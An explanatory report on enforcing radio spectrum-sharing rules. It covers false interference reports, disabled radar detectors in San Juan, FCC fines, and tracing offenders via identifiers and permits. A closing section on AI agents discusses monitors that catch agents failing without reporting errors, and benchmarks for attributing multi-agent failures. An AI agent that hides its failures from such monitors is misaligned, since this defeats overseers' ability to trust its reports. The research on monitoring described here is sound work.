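Here, sending one message costs 1. Suppose a cheating entrant ruins half of the incumbent's messages, while an honest one, which sometimes fails to notice the incumbent, ruins a tenth. The entrant will behave honestly only if the incumbent reports every real loss. To drive the entrant out, the incumbent must falsely report 40% of its messages as lost, although all of them then get through. Leaving aside background noise and time that the entrant spends in jail, the incumbent's costs are:

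| Price per report | Report nothing | Report real losses | Drive the entrant out with false reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.22 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.22 | 5.00 |

The incumbent does best to lie when reports are free, to report only real losses when the price of a report is between about 0.4 and 8, and to report nothing when the price is 10.

That range of prices can disappear if the enforcer is easily misled. Suppose false reports on 12% of messages were enough to drive the entrant out. Lying would then cost less than honest reporting at every price up to 12.5, and above 8 the incumbent would rather stay silent than report honestly, so no price would produce honest reports. Woyach therefore suggests letting entrants present an alibi, so that fewer false reports lead to punishment.

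Woyach would also give incumbents a legitimate way to get rid of a troublesome entrant. An incumbent could lease its spare time to a trusted entrant, called a "band-sitter", and the jail would protect the band-sitter's transmissions as if they were the incumbent's own. Other entrants would find the band busier and might leave, but the spectrum would stay in use. In one of her examples, the incumbent prefers leasing to a band-sitter over making false reports once a report costs more than 0.359 times as much as sending a message.

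Leasing creates a new problem if the incumbent and the entrants compete for customers. An incumbent might admit only its business partners, or fill the band with meaningless transmissions to keep rivals out. Woyach leaves this problem open.

The model also assumes that the incumbent knows when it has been harmed. A radar operator who doesn't notice missing targets will report nothing, even if there is no charge for reporting. A radio telescope has no transmissions to ban, so a regulator would have to charge an observatory for reports in some other way.

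### Telling justified objections from self-serving ones

An organisation with no stake in the result could run a useful experiment for the 6 GHz dispute by switching routers on and off in a random sample of homes near a microwave link. The link's operator would record lost data without knowing when the routers were on. Repeating the experiment with a better receiver would show how much of the problem the incumbent could solve itself. The utilities could also publish error records from before and after 2020. If the Houston forecast was right, the links there should have deteriorated as 6 GHz routers spread.

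Radar needs a different test, because operators can't report losses they don't see. Engineers could feed artificial targets into a radar and count how many it missed with and without Wi-Fi devices nearby. Observatories could publish how much data they discard and which sources of interference are responsible. Hellbourg describes satellites as the dominant source, so keeping ground-based entrants out of a band might achieve little if satellites still transmitted there.

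Regulators can also judge an objection by how the incumbent behaves. In their first complaint about Nominet, the broadcasters identified faults that the company could check and correct, but their later allegations contained nothing that anyone could investigate. Regulators have more reason to trust an objection if the incumbent says in advance what level of interference it could accept and what measurement would change its mind.

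## Do users keep to the rules once they are admitted?

Two radio regimes have depended heavily on users following the rules once admitted. In parts of the 5 GHz range, Wi-Fi devices must detect radar themselves and move to another frequency, a procedure called dynamic frequency selection. In the television band, device owners had to register truthful details with a central database. Users broke the rules in both bands, but some owners whose 5 GHz devices interfered with radar had apparently done nothing wrong.

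### How a device detects radar and leaves

In 2003 the FCC opened the frequencies of airport weather radars to Wi-Fi and similar devices, on condition that they could detect radar. The first of these devices went on sale in 2006. Many buyers were small internet providers, which used outdoor radio links to connect remote customers to a station with a wired connection. In each network, a controller called an access point looks for radar on behalf of every device connected to it.

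Sanders, Drocella and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons Learned from the Development and Deployment*, a US government review by engineers who helped to develop the procedure, set out the steps:

1. Before using a channel, the access point stays silent and monitors it for at least 60 seconds. If it detects radar, it chooses another channel and starts again.
2. Once the network is running, the access point keeps looking for radar pulses in the gaps between its own transmissions.
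3. If it detects any, the whole network has ten seconds to change channel. During that time it may transmit for only about 260 milliseconds in total.
4. The network must stay off the old channel for 30 minutes, and the access point must repeat the 60-second check before returning.

The access point must react to any radar signal stronger than −64 dBm, about 0.4 billionths of a watt, or −62 dBm if it transmits at low power. Government engineers worked out this threshold from the harm a device could do to radar. In their tests, radars began to lose targets when interference was a quarter as strong as the receiver's own noise. Radio signals generally weaken by the same amount in both directions, so if a device receives the radar very faintly, its own signal should be too faint to disturb the radar.

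### What a false alarm costs

An access point that mistakes another signal for radar must leave the channel as if the radar were real. Its customers lose service for at least a minute unless it has already checked a second channel. It can't use the original channel for at least 31 minutes, including the time needed to check it again. With three false alarms a day, a provider would lose the channel for at least 93 minutes, or about 6% of the time. This matters little if there are plenty of other channels, but a provider with only one suitable channel would have no service during those periods.

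Device owners are tempted to turn off radar detection, because false alarms interrupt their customers' connections and the radar operator may not notice the resulting interference. Manufacturers face a similar temptation, because a detector that ignores doubtful signals interrupts customers less often but misses more radars.

Certification therefore sets a minimum. A device must detect at least 60% of the bursts of test pulses that represent airport weather radar. A radar's beam sweeps past the same place repeatedly, so a device that misses one pass can detect a later one. The weather radar in San Juan, Puerto Rico, passes every 20 seconds, so a device with an independent 60% chance of detecting each pass would detect the radar within a minute about 94% of the time. However, a detector that doesn't recognise a particular radar's pulses will miss every pass.

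### The interference in San Juan

In early 2009 the Federal Aviation Administration reported interference with its weather radars at several airports. These radars detect wind shear, a sudden change in the wind that contributed to at least 32 aircraft accidents and incidents that killed more than 600 people between 1964 and 1986. The interference blacked out lines on the radar display. It was worst in San Juan, followed by the New York area.

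Carroll, Sanders and colleagues (2010) describe two weeks of measurements in San Juan that March in *Case Study*. They found interference on ten bearings from the radar. Noise from a cruise ship caused the interference on one bearing, and Wi-Fi-type devices caused it on the other nine. The devices were on tall buildings and hilltop towers, many of them with a clear path to the radar.

The devices missed the radar even though its signal was strong. On the rooftops where the engineers measured it, the signal was at least 10,000 times the detection threshold. On one rooftop, it stayed above the threshold for nearly all of a full six-minute scan, even while the beam pointed out over the ocean.

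The engineers then tested three models. They used the actual radar where they could, and the artificial pulses from the FCC's certification test:

| Model | Certification pulses | Actual radar |
|---|---|---|
| A | Detected consistently | Missed during the 60-second check, then detected late or not at all |
| B | Never detected | Never detected |
| C | Detected consistently | Not tested |

A rooftop unit of model A completed its 60-second check and started transmitting on the radar's frequency. It took three minutes to detect the radar in one trial and five in the next. When the engineers turned its antenna sideways, the unit took 12 minutes, and when they pointed the antenna away from the radar, the unit had still not reacted after 15. Another unit of the same model detected the certification pulses immediately.

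Model B had no FCC identification number on its case. Its menu let the user switch off radar detection, which the rules forbid, but the unit failed to detect the radar even with detection on.

### Why certified devices missed the radar

Model A had trouble with the spacing of the radar's pulses. The certification test for weather radar used a single interval of about 1.4 milliseconds, while the real radars used 24 intervals ranging from 0.5 to 3.1 milliseconds. In a follow-up, also called *Case Study*, Carroll, Sanders and colleagues (2011) tested devices on a roof near a working radar in Oklahoma City, using five of those intervals. Model A detected the radar every time at the shortest interval and never at the other four. Five other devices detected it at all five, although one was running experimental software from its manufacturer. A reliable detector was therefore possible, but the certification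 test didn't distinguish it from a poor one.

A software update caused a different failure. In the laboratory, a unit of model C missed all the certification pulses and every simulated weather radar signal. The same model had passed the FCC's tests, but its manufacturer had since changed the software. The manufacturer supplied another update after the FCC contacted it, and the device then detected all 24 versions of the radar signal.

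Owners could also weaken a detector by following the instructions. Model A let them choose how to divide its time between transmitting and listening. The manual suggested transmitting for 75% of the time, which carries more data but leaves less time to look for radar:

| Time transmitting / listening | Certification pulses detected |
|---|---|
| 45% / 55% (the setting for certification) | 100% |
| 60% / 40% | 80% |
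| 75% / 25% (the manual's suggestion) | 40% |
| 95% / 5% (the highest the device allowed) | 0% |

At the manual's setting, the device would have failed its certification test.

### What owners did wrong

Many owners broke the rules. Manufacturers sold the same device in several countries and let the buyer select the country from a menu. Most countries did not require radar detection, so an American owner could switch it off by selecting Brazil. Sanders and colleagues report that operators quickly told one another that this "improved" performance, because it ended the minute-long checks and the forced changes of channel. Some owners fitted more powerful antennas to reach distant customers, and others imported equipment that the FCC had never certified.

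The review attributes most of the interference either to unauthorised changes by owners or to detectors that missed radars because the certification test was too narrow, but doesn't say how much each contributed. The FCC's 2012 warning to the industry, *TDWR and U-NII Devices*, said that most of the devices behind the interference were breaking the agency's rules. But CommLawBlog's *Use of unlicensed transmitter on non-certified frequency brings fine* (2011) pointed out that even compliant devices with working detection had interfered with radars.

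The remedies depended on the cause:

| Cause | Who could have prevented it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Certification pulses too unlike real radar | The officials who designed the test | More varied test pulses |
| Software update that breaks detection | The manufacturer | A corrected update, once somebody notices the fault |
| Wrong country selected | The owner, or the manufacturer | A fixed setting on devices sold in the United States |
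| Unapproved antenna | The owner or installer | Special connectors that make it harder to fit another antenna |
| Uncertified device | The owner or seller | Inspections and fines |

Fining owners can discourage the last three, but it doesn't improve a certification test, and an owner can hardly be expected to know that an official update has disabled the detector. The FCC can still order any device that causes interference to be shut down, even if it is certified and its owner has set it up correctly.

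The FCC also stopped certifying new devices of this kind for nearly three years while engineers investigated. This penalised every manufacturer, including those whose detectors worked. Sanders and colleagues say the industry began to police its own installations, largely to avoid another suspension. This is the government engineers' judgement, not a measured effect, but a company that can't launch a new product has more at stake than one facing a small fine.

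### Compliance that doesn't protect the radar

The same weakness in certification affected the radars that track rockets at Cape Canaveral in Florida. These radars usually send 160 pulses per second, but the certification tests went no lower than about 300. Several times, the radar operators aimed the beam straight at interfering devices to make them leave the frequency, but none did.

Local staff estimated that only a tenth of the interference was on frequencies where devices had to detect radar. The rest was on frequencies that the FCC had opened without that requirement, and most of the users causing it were probably breaking no rule until somebody told them to stop.

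Air Force and FCC engineers documented hundreds of cases around the Cape. Most owners left the channel when asked, although one internet provider repeatedly tried to return. But as soon as one user left, another found the channel empty and moved in. Some devices also went back to their original channel after a power cut because they hadn't stored the new setting. Interference with the radar could therefore continue even if nearly every owner cooperated. Asking users to leave a common resource one at a time doesn't work if newcomers don't know why the space is free.

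### The fines

In its early cases, the FCC usually imposed fines of up to $25,000. It fined AT&T that amount in 2012 for a transmitter on the roof of the Miramar Plaza building in San Juan (TV Tech, *FCC Fines AT&T $25,000 for Errant Broadband Transmitter*). In the Denver area, the internet provider Skybeam had to pay $12,000. Agents confirmed in September 2011 that its device was causing radar interference by having it switched off and on (TV Tech, *FCC cites Skybeam for FAA 5 GHz radar interference*). The final order came more than two years later, in February 2014.

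In August 2013 the FCC proposed the largest of these fines, $202,000, against Towerstream, a provider whose equipment had interfered with radars in New York and Florida. Complaints traceable to the company went back to 2009, according to TV Tech's *Towerstream cited for FAA radar interference*, and the interference had continued despite several warnings. In *FCC Increases Penalties for Alleged Interference*, the lawyer Halm (2013) took the case as a sign that the FCC meant to raise its penalties to deter others. The FCC and Towerstream settled in July 2016.

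Later fines were much smaller. In August 2019 the FCC proposed fining three providers, Boom Solutions, Integra Wireless and WinPR, $25,000 each because their devices had interfered with the San Juan radar while detection was off. The FCC said $25,000 was the most it could impose for the alleged offences, as Eggerton reports in *FCC Cites WISPs for Alleged Interference with Weather Systems*.

WinPR never replied to the notice, and the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2019) made the company's fine final that November. Boom Solutions said it had fixed the problem and asked for a smaller fine because of its finances, but it sent no evidence. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2020) imposed the full amount that February, nearly 16 months after officials found the company's detectors disabled.

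Two more San Juan cases followed. News is My Business' *2 Puerto Rico co.'s face $25K fines from FCC* reports proposed fines of $25,000 each for WiFi Services Caribbean and Buzzer Net. Both had received written warnings in 2018. After its warning, WiFi Services Caribbean told the FCC it had installed and configured its devices properly. Officials later traced interference to its equipment at Miramar Plaza, the building where AT&T's transmitter had been. The FCC order *WiFi Services Caribbean, Inc., San Juan, Puerto Rico* made the company's fine final in 2020.

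Pillsbury's *FCC Enforcement Monitor ~ May 2020* (2020), a law firm's newsletter, shows how the FCC calculated one such fine. The FCC charged $10,000 for operating without authorisation and another $10,000 for failing to enable detection. It then added only a quarter more, $5,000, because the provider had failed to fix the problem after a warning and had falsely claimed that its equipment complied.

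Whether a $25,000 fine deters a provider depends on how much it gains by breaking the rules and how likely it is to have to pay. Suppose disabling detection saves a provider $500 a month in lost service, and the FCC takes 18 months to act. The provider gains $9,000, so the fine deters it only if the chance of having to pay is more than 36%. A provider that plans to stop at the first warning may have even less to fear. Of the 53 enforcement actions between 2007 and September 2019 that Sanders and colleagues list, 17 were notices of unauthorised operation, which warn the recipient but carry no fine.

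Collecting a fine can take further effort, because the FCC may have to refer an unpaid one to the Justice Department. *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Levy Fines* (Winslow, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Court voted eight to one to uphold the FCC's power to issue fines, in a dispute with AT&T and Verizon. The ruling doesn't make the FCC's cases any faster.

### Weak deterrence or better detection?

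Fourteen companies in Puerto Rico account for 22 of the 53 actions, but 12 of those companies appear in connection with only one case. A single case can appear on the list several times, for example as a proposed fine and then a final one, so the 22 actions do not necessarily mean that fines had little effect there.

Most companies on the list did not reappear after a penalty or warning, but new offenders kept appearing. The exceptions are Ayustar, which the FCC fined in January 2010 and proposed to fine again in July 2011, and CMARR, which it warned in 2011 and proposed to fine in 2014. Fines may have deterred the companies that received them without deterring others. Some companies may also have closed, or kept breaking the rules without the FCC noticing.

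Local conditions explain part of the concentration. Puerto Rico's rugged terrain makes radio links an attractive way to connect customers, and providers put their equipment on high ground with a direct view of the radar. The same violation in a flatter city might cause no interference and go unnoticed. FCC agents also became much better at finding these devices after the 2009 investigation, so the number of cases could have risen even if the number of violations fell.

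But better detection can't explain why some companies' violations continued after a warning. Buzzer Net was cautioned in October 2017, eight months before its written warning. Sanders and colleagues say a few operators kept breaking the rules even after the FCC had caught and fined them. This is good evidence that the penalties were too weak for some users, but it doesn't show whether violations became more or less common overall.

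Old equipment could also account for some of the later cases. Manufacturers informally estimated that half of these devices would still be in use ten years after purchase. Fixing the country setting on new models did not stop owners of older ones from selecting Brazil.

Radar data could measure compliance better than the list of fines. The FAA could publish how often interference blacked out part of the San Juan display each month, and compare the periods before and after each fine. Those figures would not depend on how many inspectors were searching. If interference fell while the number of cases rose, the rise would probably be due to better detection. If both stayed high, the fines were probably a weak deterrent. One device can black out several bearings at once, so the figures would be more useful for showing a trend than for counting offenders.

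### False registrations in the television band

In 2015 the broadcasters reported that more than a third of the fixed devices in the television-band database had wrong locations, which would be more than 180 devices. They found false data in all nine fields that owners had to complete.

One reply was that some of the entries were tests. A test entry with no transmitter behind it can't cause interference, so there were probably fewer dangerous registrations than the broadcasters' figure implied. This would also fit with how little actual interference they could cite. But a database that accepts an invented location for a test will accept one from the owner of a working radio too. Mixing test entries with real ones also made it hard for television stations to tell which to worry about.

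A radio's registered location can be wrong by mistake or on purpose, and the remedy has to work in both cases. An installer might register a radio at the workshop, mount it on a customer's roof 20 kilometres away and forget to update the entry. An owner might enter a distant town because more channels are free there.

Since the FCC's 2019 decision to make fixed devices determine their own positions, owners don't have to remember to update a device's position, and they have lost the easiest way to lie about it. The decision doesn't ensure that the owner's name or telephone number is correct, so a station might know exactly where an interfering radio is and still be unable to reach its owner. An owner who can alter the device might also make it report a false position, which would bring back the problem the FCC had at 5 GHz.

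### Where the two regimes failed

At 5 GHz, owners bypassed the rule built into their devices. In the television band, devices could work as designed and still use the wrong channels, because the database accepted whatever their owners entered.

False registrations are easier to find than disabled radar detection. The broadcasters discovered them by examining the database, without visiting any radios. Somebody can discover that an owner has switched off radar detection only by opening the device's menus, testing it with radar pulses or waiting for it to cause interference. False registrations are also easier to correct, since a database operator can refuse to give a device any channels until its owner corrects the entry. At 5 GHz, an official has to find the device and persuade or order the owner to change it.

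The incentives also differ. The owner of a 5 GHz link benefits every day from avoiding checks and false alarms, so some owners will look for a way around any setting they can reach. Sanders and colleagues want manufacturers to lock sharing features as firmly as possible, because they conclude that some installers will disable such a feature if they can, even knowing they will eventually have to pay a fine. In the television band, a false location brings the owner little benefit where plenty of channels are free, so simple checks on each entry might prevent most errors there.

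Both regimes placed too much trust in installers. The FCC expected "professional" installers to set up the outdoor 5 GHz devices, and the television-band rules relied on them too. The title gave regulators little assurance, because installers did not have to prove their competence and had no licence to lose if they did the job badly.

### What an audit would need to measure

The existing figures don't show how common violations are in either band. The FCC's list of 5 GHz cases includes only violators who caused noticeable interference and whom officials found. It also doesn't include the total number of devices, so we can't calculate a violation rate from it.

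Government engineers buy some 5 GHz devices from ordinary shops and test them, but they can afford only a handful of tests a year and can't buy models that cost more than $3,000. These tests can reveal a manufacturer's mistake but not what owners do after installation.

A better audit would select installed devices at random within 35 kilometres of a weather radar, the distance within which the FCC tells operators to take special precautions. Inspectors would record each device's software version, country setting, antenna and listening time, then send it realistic radar pulses. This would distinguish owners who had disabled detection from those whose certified detectors didn't work. If inspectors checked 300 devices and found none with detection disabled, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of owners in the area had disabled it.

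The main difficulty would be drawing a fair sample. The FCC encourages operators near weather radars to register their devices, but registration is voluntary, and operators who have broken the rules have a reason not to register, so inspectors would also have to search for unregistered transmitters.

In the television band, auditors could first set aside entries for devices that had never requested a list of channels, since most of those entries are probably tests. They would then visit a random sample of the remaining locations and try to contact the owners. For each wrong location, they would compare the channels the database offered with those it should have offered. An error of 100 metres might make no difference, but a device registered in the wrong state could be using a local station's channel.

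## Can harm be traced to whoever caused it?

An audit can show that a device breaks the rules, but penalising its owner for interference also requires evidence that the device caused the interference. Radio engineers have built systems that collect such evidence automatically, within seconds. With AI agents, the difficulty is often in deciding which one to blame, and researchers may disagree even when they have a complete record of what every agent did.

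### How blame goes wrong

An enforcer may mistake noise for an offence. Some of the interference in San Juan, for example, came from a cruise ship.

The harm may also be the sum of many lawful uses. Suppose an incumbent can tolerate 10 units of interference and 12 entrants each contribute 0.9, for a total of 10.8. The harm would disappear if any one entrant stopped, so no entrant is more to blame than another.

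Offenders can copy or forge an identity. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Spectrum Sensing under Spectrum Misuse Behaviors*, describe radios that imitate an incumbent's signal to keep entrants off a free channel, and access points that copy the hardware address of an authorised one. The enforcer generally has no independent record of who is transmitting lawfully, so it has to infer this from signals that the offender may have faked.

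A company that wants a rival off the band could also try to make the rival's radios look responsible for interference they did not cause.

### When most of the accused are innocent

A detector that seldom raises false alarms can still flag mostly innocent users if offences are rare. Suppose 10,000 users share a band and ten of them break the rules in a given week. The detector catches 90% of offenders and wrongly flags 1% of honest users. It will flag nine offenders and about 100 honest users, so about 92% of those flagged are innocent.

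If p is the share of users who offend, and every accusation leads to punishment, the share of punishments that fall on real offenders is

p × P_catch / (p × P_catch + (1 − p) × P_wrong)

With 1,000 offenders instead of ten, about 91% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. An effective deterrent therefore makes the detector's alarms less reliable, because offences become rarer while honest users trigger as many false alarms as before.

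Monitors of AI agents have the same problem. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) built a monitor that looks for runs in which an agent fails without reporting an error. When it is set to wrongly flag 10% of successful runs, a quarter of its alerts are correct if 5% of runs fail, and only 6% are correct if 1% fail. They recommend using it to decide which runs a person should review first.

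### Tracing a transmitter by hand

An inspector turns a directional antenna until the signal is strongest, which gives a bearing towards the source. Bearings from two or more places cross at the transmitter. The inspector can then confirm the source by having the suspect device switched off and on, as FCC agents did with Skybeam's transmitter near Denver in 2011.

In another Denver case, agents found the source in about a week, but the interference continued for more than four years. According to the FCC's *Citation and Order* (2026), T-Mobile complained on 27 January 2022 about interference at one of its mobile phone sites. On 4 February, agents traced the interference to two electronic billboards on a nearby building. Such billboards don't need a licence for the radio energy they give off, but their owner must turn them off if the FCC finds that they cause harmful interference.

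The FCC sent the owner, Modern Holdings, a warning letter that April. A representative acknowledged the letter but refused to let agents onto the property to run tests. Agents went back several times up to August 2025 and found the billboards still interfering. In June 2026 T-Mobile reported that the interference was continuing, and in August the FCC issued a formal citation ordering the company to stop.

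The citation does not impose a fine. Because the FCC doesn't otherwise regulate billboard owners, the law generally requires it to issue a citation first and give the owner a chance to respond, as Pillsbury's *FCC Enforcement Monitor* (2026) explains. The FCC can fine the owner only if the violation continues after that, but the fine can also take account of the owner's conduct before the citation. The maximum is $25,132 per day for each violation, capped at $188,491, which a continuing violation would reach in eight days.

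Faster tracing would have made little difference here, because the FCC knew the source from the second week. The refused inspection weakened the FCC's evidence, since agents could not switch the billboards off to see whether the interference stopped. They instead took measurements all around T-Mobile's site in June 2024 and found no other likely source. These measurements are good evidence against a fixed billboard that runs for years, but an inspector could not build a similar case against a radio that changes frequency every few seconds.

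An enforcer can look for the culprit by switching suspects off one at a time. With 100 suspects, finding one culprit would take about 50 tests on average. Switching off half the remaining suspects each time would reduce that to about seven tests, but would interrupt many more innocent users. In *Sensing and Stopping Interfering Secondary Users*, Weldegebriel, Hellbourg and colleagues (2025) object that switching suspects off is slow and interrupts innocent users.

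It also gives misleading results when the harm is cumulative. With the 12 entrants described above, switching off any one reduces the total to 9.9, which is within the limit, so whichever entrant the enforcer tests first appears responsible. With 15 such entrants, switching off any one reduces the total only from 13.5 to 12.6, which is still over the limit, so no entrant appears responsible.

### An identifier written into the signal

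Weldegebriel and colleagues propose StopSec, a system in which each entrant's signal carries an identifier that the incumbent can read. If a regulator can stop interference within seconds, it doesn't have to prevent every case in advance. Under one standard model of how signals travel, keeping interference within the limit 95% of the time requires a safety margin of 16 dB. Raising that to 99.99% of the time requires 37 dB, which makes the area closed to entrants about 25 times as large.

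StopSec works as follows:

1. The entrant picks a random 26-bit number as a temporary identifier, or pseudonym. It adds five bits for error correction and a seven-bit marker that shows where the pseudonym begins.
2. The entrant's signal consists of 64 to 256 narrow frequencies side by side. It reserves one of them for the pseudonym and turns the power on that frequency on and off in a known pattern. One pattern means 0 and another means 1. Each packet of data carries one bit, so a complete pseudonym takes 38 packets.
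3. The incumbent's receiver measures the power on that frequency and compares its rise and fall with the two patterns.
4. If the marker and the error check are valid, the receiver reports the pseudonym and the time to a database.
5. Entrants check the database regularly. An entrant that finds its own pseudonym there moves to another band.

The receiver can read a pseudonym in a signal too weak to decode because it only needs to measure the signal's power. Each bit of the pseudonym lasts for a whole packet, so the receiver can average many measurements of it.

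The researchers tested StopSec outdoors on the POWDER wireless testbed, with three entrants on rooftops 330, 570 and 590 metres from the incumbent's receiver. It worked even when an entrant's signal was a tenth as strong as the receiver's own noise (10 dB below it).

The paper's figures for how quickly StopSec stops a single entrant are inconsistent. For signals stronger than −8 dB, the detailed results give an average of less than 270 milliseconds, while the abstract gives less than 150 milliseconds. For signals at −10 dB, the introduction gives less than 650 milliseconds and the abstract a few seconds. Even the slowest of these is far quicker than the 300 seconds allowed for the databases at 3.5 GHz to clear a channel for naval radar. When all three entrants interfered at once, StopSec stopped the one with the strongest signal first and needed up to ten seconds to stop them all.

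The researchers measured reading errors separately. When they spread the pattern across the whole signal, the receiver misread about seven bits in 10,000 at an energy per bit 11 dB below the noise level. At that rate, about 97% of 38-bit pseudonyms would arrive without errors. Using one reserved frequency requires 2–4 dB more for the same accuracy, but it leaves the entrant's own data intact, while spreading the pattern degraded the entrant's link by up to 2 dB.

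If an offender's pseudonym is misread, the offender will usually escape, but someone else will rarely be falsely accused, because there are 67 million possible pseudonyms and hardly any are in use at one time. If 10,000 entrants are transmitting, the chance that a random pseudonym belongs to one of them is about 1 in 6,700.

Cumulative harm remains a problem. The receiver reports an entrant only if its signal is strong enough to read, which in these tests meant at least about a tenth of the noise power. Twenty entrants, each at a twentieth of the noise power, would together add interference equal to the noise, but the receiver might not identify any of them.

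### The trial at Owens Valley Radio Observatory

Radio telescopes make the source of interference harder to identify because they usually store only the power received at each frequency over time, not the signal itself. In *RFI Detection and Identification at OVRO Using Pseudonymetry* (2025), Weldegebriel, Li and colleagues tested whether power data from Owens Valley Radio Observatory in California was enough to identify the source.

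They transmitted at 920 MHz with an identifier on one of 64 narrow frequencies, at 20 signal strengths from 20 dB below the noise to 5 dB above it. The transmitter and the telescope used different time steps, one of 10.7 microseconds and the other of 11.1. The software therefore resampled the recording before comparing it with the pattern, because the two would otherwise have gradually drifted out of step.

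Fewer than 1% of bits were wrong when the signal was stronger than about −8 dB, and almost none at −6 dB. Even a 1% error rate would spoil about a quarter of 28-bit identifiers, but the transmitter repeated its identifier about 163 times in five seconds, so the software had many chances to read it.

The trial shows that an observatory could identify a marked transmitter with equipment it already has, and could also search old recordings. But Weldegebriel and colleagues analysed the data afterwards, so they did not test whether an observatory could stop the interference in time to save an observation. Errors also increased below −10 dB, and much weaker signals can interfere with observations that average hours of data.

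### Permits and patrols

In both systems, a radio that omits the mark stays anonymous. An earlier scheme treats the missing mark as the offence. In *Enforcing Dynamic Spectrum Access with Spectrum Permits*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2012) compare it to a car park where the owner sends out wardens to look for cars without a valid ticket, rather than building a control into every car.

The radio version needs a permit that nobody can copy and reuse. An authorised user receives a secret number and repeatedly applies a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. This produces a chain of keys, which the user transmits in reverse order, for example one per minute. A patrolling device gets the last key in the chain from a database and repeatedly applies the function to the key it has just received. If it reaches the last key in the right number of steps, the permit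 is valid. An eavesdropper can copy the current key but can't calculate the next one. Yang and colleagues point out that fixed identifiers lack this protection, because offenders can forge hardware addresses and even reproduce the small imperfections that make each radio's signal distinctive.

*Towards Practical Spectrum Permits* (Nika, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) showed that a smartphone with a $20 receiver could check spectrum permits. It misread fewer than 5% of permits when the signal was more than 7 dB above the noise, which usually means within 200 to 300 metres of an outdoor Wi-Fi access point. StopSec's receiver worked with signals about 50 times weaker relative to the noise.

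Even a 5% error rate is high if the patrol treats an unreadable permit as a missing one. When Nika and colleagues carried a receiver around a room, two of 12 permits were unreadable. They consider this a small effect that error correction could fix. Without error correction, such a patrol would have accused an honest user in two of the 12 checks.

They also considered three ways to cheat:

- **Copying a permit.** Each user transmits a key only once, so a repeated key gives the copier away. The copier may escape notice in places where the patrol can't hear the original.
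- **Hiding behind a lawful user.** An offender transmits without a permit at the same time as somebody who has one. The patrol estimates how strong the lawful signal should be from the permit and looks for extra power.
- **Framing a lawful user.** An attacker drowns out a valid permit with a false one, so that the victim appears to have no permission. This also adds power that the patrol can detect.

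The defences against hiding and framing depend on the estimate of signal strength, which was accurate only up to about 8 dB. Permits are hard to read below about 7 dB, so a patrol can rely on both the estimate and the permit only between about 7 and 8 dB.

A missing permit also shows only that someone is transmitting unlawfully. The patrol has to locate the transmitter to find out who, much as the agents in Denver did.

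### Privacy and false trails

StopSec gives each entrant a new pseudonym after every complete transmission of the old one, so that nobody can use the pseudonyms to follow a device over time. The database has no record of who owns them. This protects honest users, but it also means the system can request that an entrant leave but can't punish it or recognise it as a repeat offender. StopSec also depends on entrants to look up their own pseudonyms and obey the result.

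To impose penalties, a regulator could have a trusted body keep a sealed record linking pseudonyms to owners and unseal an entry only after a report of interference. That record would be valuable to hackers, and owners would have to trust that nobody used it for any other purpose.

Even if entrants are anonymous, an attacker could frame an innocent one by picking up its pseudonym and retransmitting it near the incumbent. The incumbent would report the pseudonym, and the innocent entrant would leave the band. Weldegebriel and colleagues suggest rejecting pseudonyms that arrive later than expected and using direction-finding to locate the attacker. A fast enough relay might still pass the timing check. The entrant's own records would not clear it, because they would show that it had used the pseudonym at that time. It would need separate evidence that its signal could not have reached the incumbent.

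An attacker could also put false reports directly into the database. StopSec therefore accepts reports only from authenticated incumbents or bodies acting for them, and keeps a log of who submitted each one. This excludes outsiders, but an incumbent could still submit a false report.

### Which AI agent caused the failure?

Researchers who study teams of AI agents usually start with a log of what each agent did and in what order. They don't have to identify an unknown sender, but they still have to decide which action caused the failure.

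*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a data set of 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 agent teams. Three experts looked for the "decisive error" in each log, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This took them 84 hours in total, and they were initially unsure about 15–30% of their answers.

Zhang and colleagues then gave language models the same task. In one method, the model read the whole log at once. In another, it read one step at a time until it noticed a mistake. In a third, it repeatedly split the log in half and kept the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step.

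The best results since then come from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Its method maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then picks out suspicious steps and traces each one back to its sources and forward to its effects. In one log, an agent retrieved a correct table of film rankings, a second agent overlooked a film in it, and a later step repeated the wrong total. The method correctly attributed the error to the second agent.

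| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, Zhang and colleagues | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, text logs, Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |

On the original data set, this still means blaming the wrong agent in 28% of cases. Newer models account for part of the improvement. When Deng and colleagues gave the same model the whole log, it identified the right agent 62.5% of the time but the right step only 17.9% of the time, so most of the improvement in identifying steps came from the mapping.

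The higher scores on Who&When Pro are harder to interpret because its creators planted the errors, and inserting an error can leave traces in the log. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, wrote a simple program that examined the words of each step without comparing them with the rest of the log. It found 95–100% of the errors in two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro. In one of these, the agent's written reasoning also stopped after the planted error. Models trained on those logs scored almost 100%, then lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao filled in reasoning for the later steps.

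General-purpose models without that training lost at most nine points. Deng and colleagues also used general-purpose models, so this clue probably doesn't explain their results. But a method that finds planted errors may do worse on mistakes that agents make on their own. On another data set, a similar word-based program found 66% of planted errors and only 20% of natural ones, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%.

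The results also depend on how answers are scored. In a test where several agents could be at fault, Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When they required exactly the right set of agents, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

### Harm without a single culprit

Some of the disagreement over blame comes from the failures themselves. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently reviewed 289 logs and disagreed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases, partly because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. An expert who thinks the agents should have searched the web first will blame a different step than one who thinks writing code first was reasonable.

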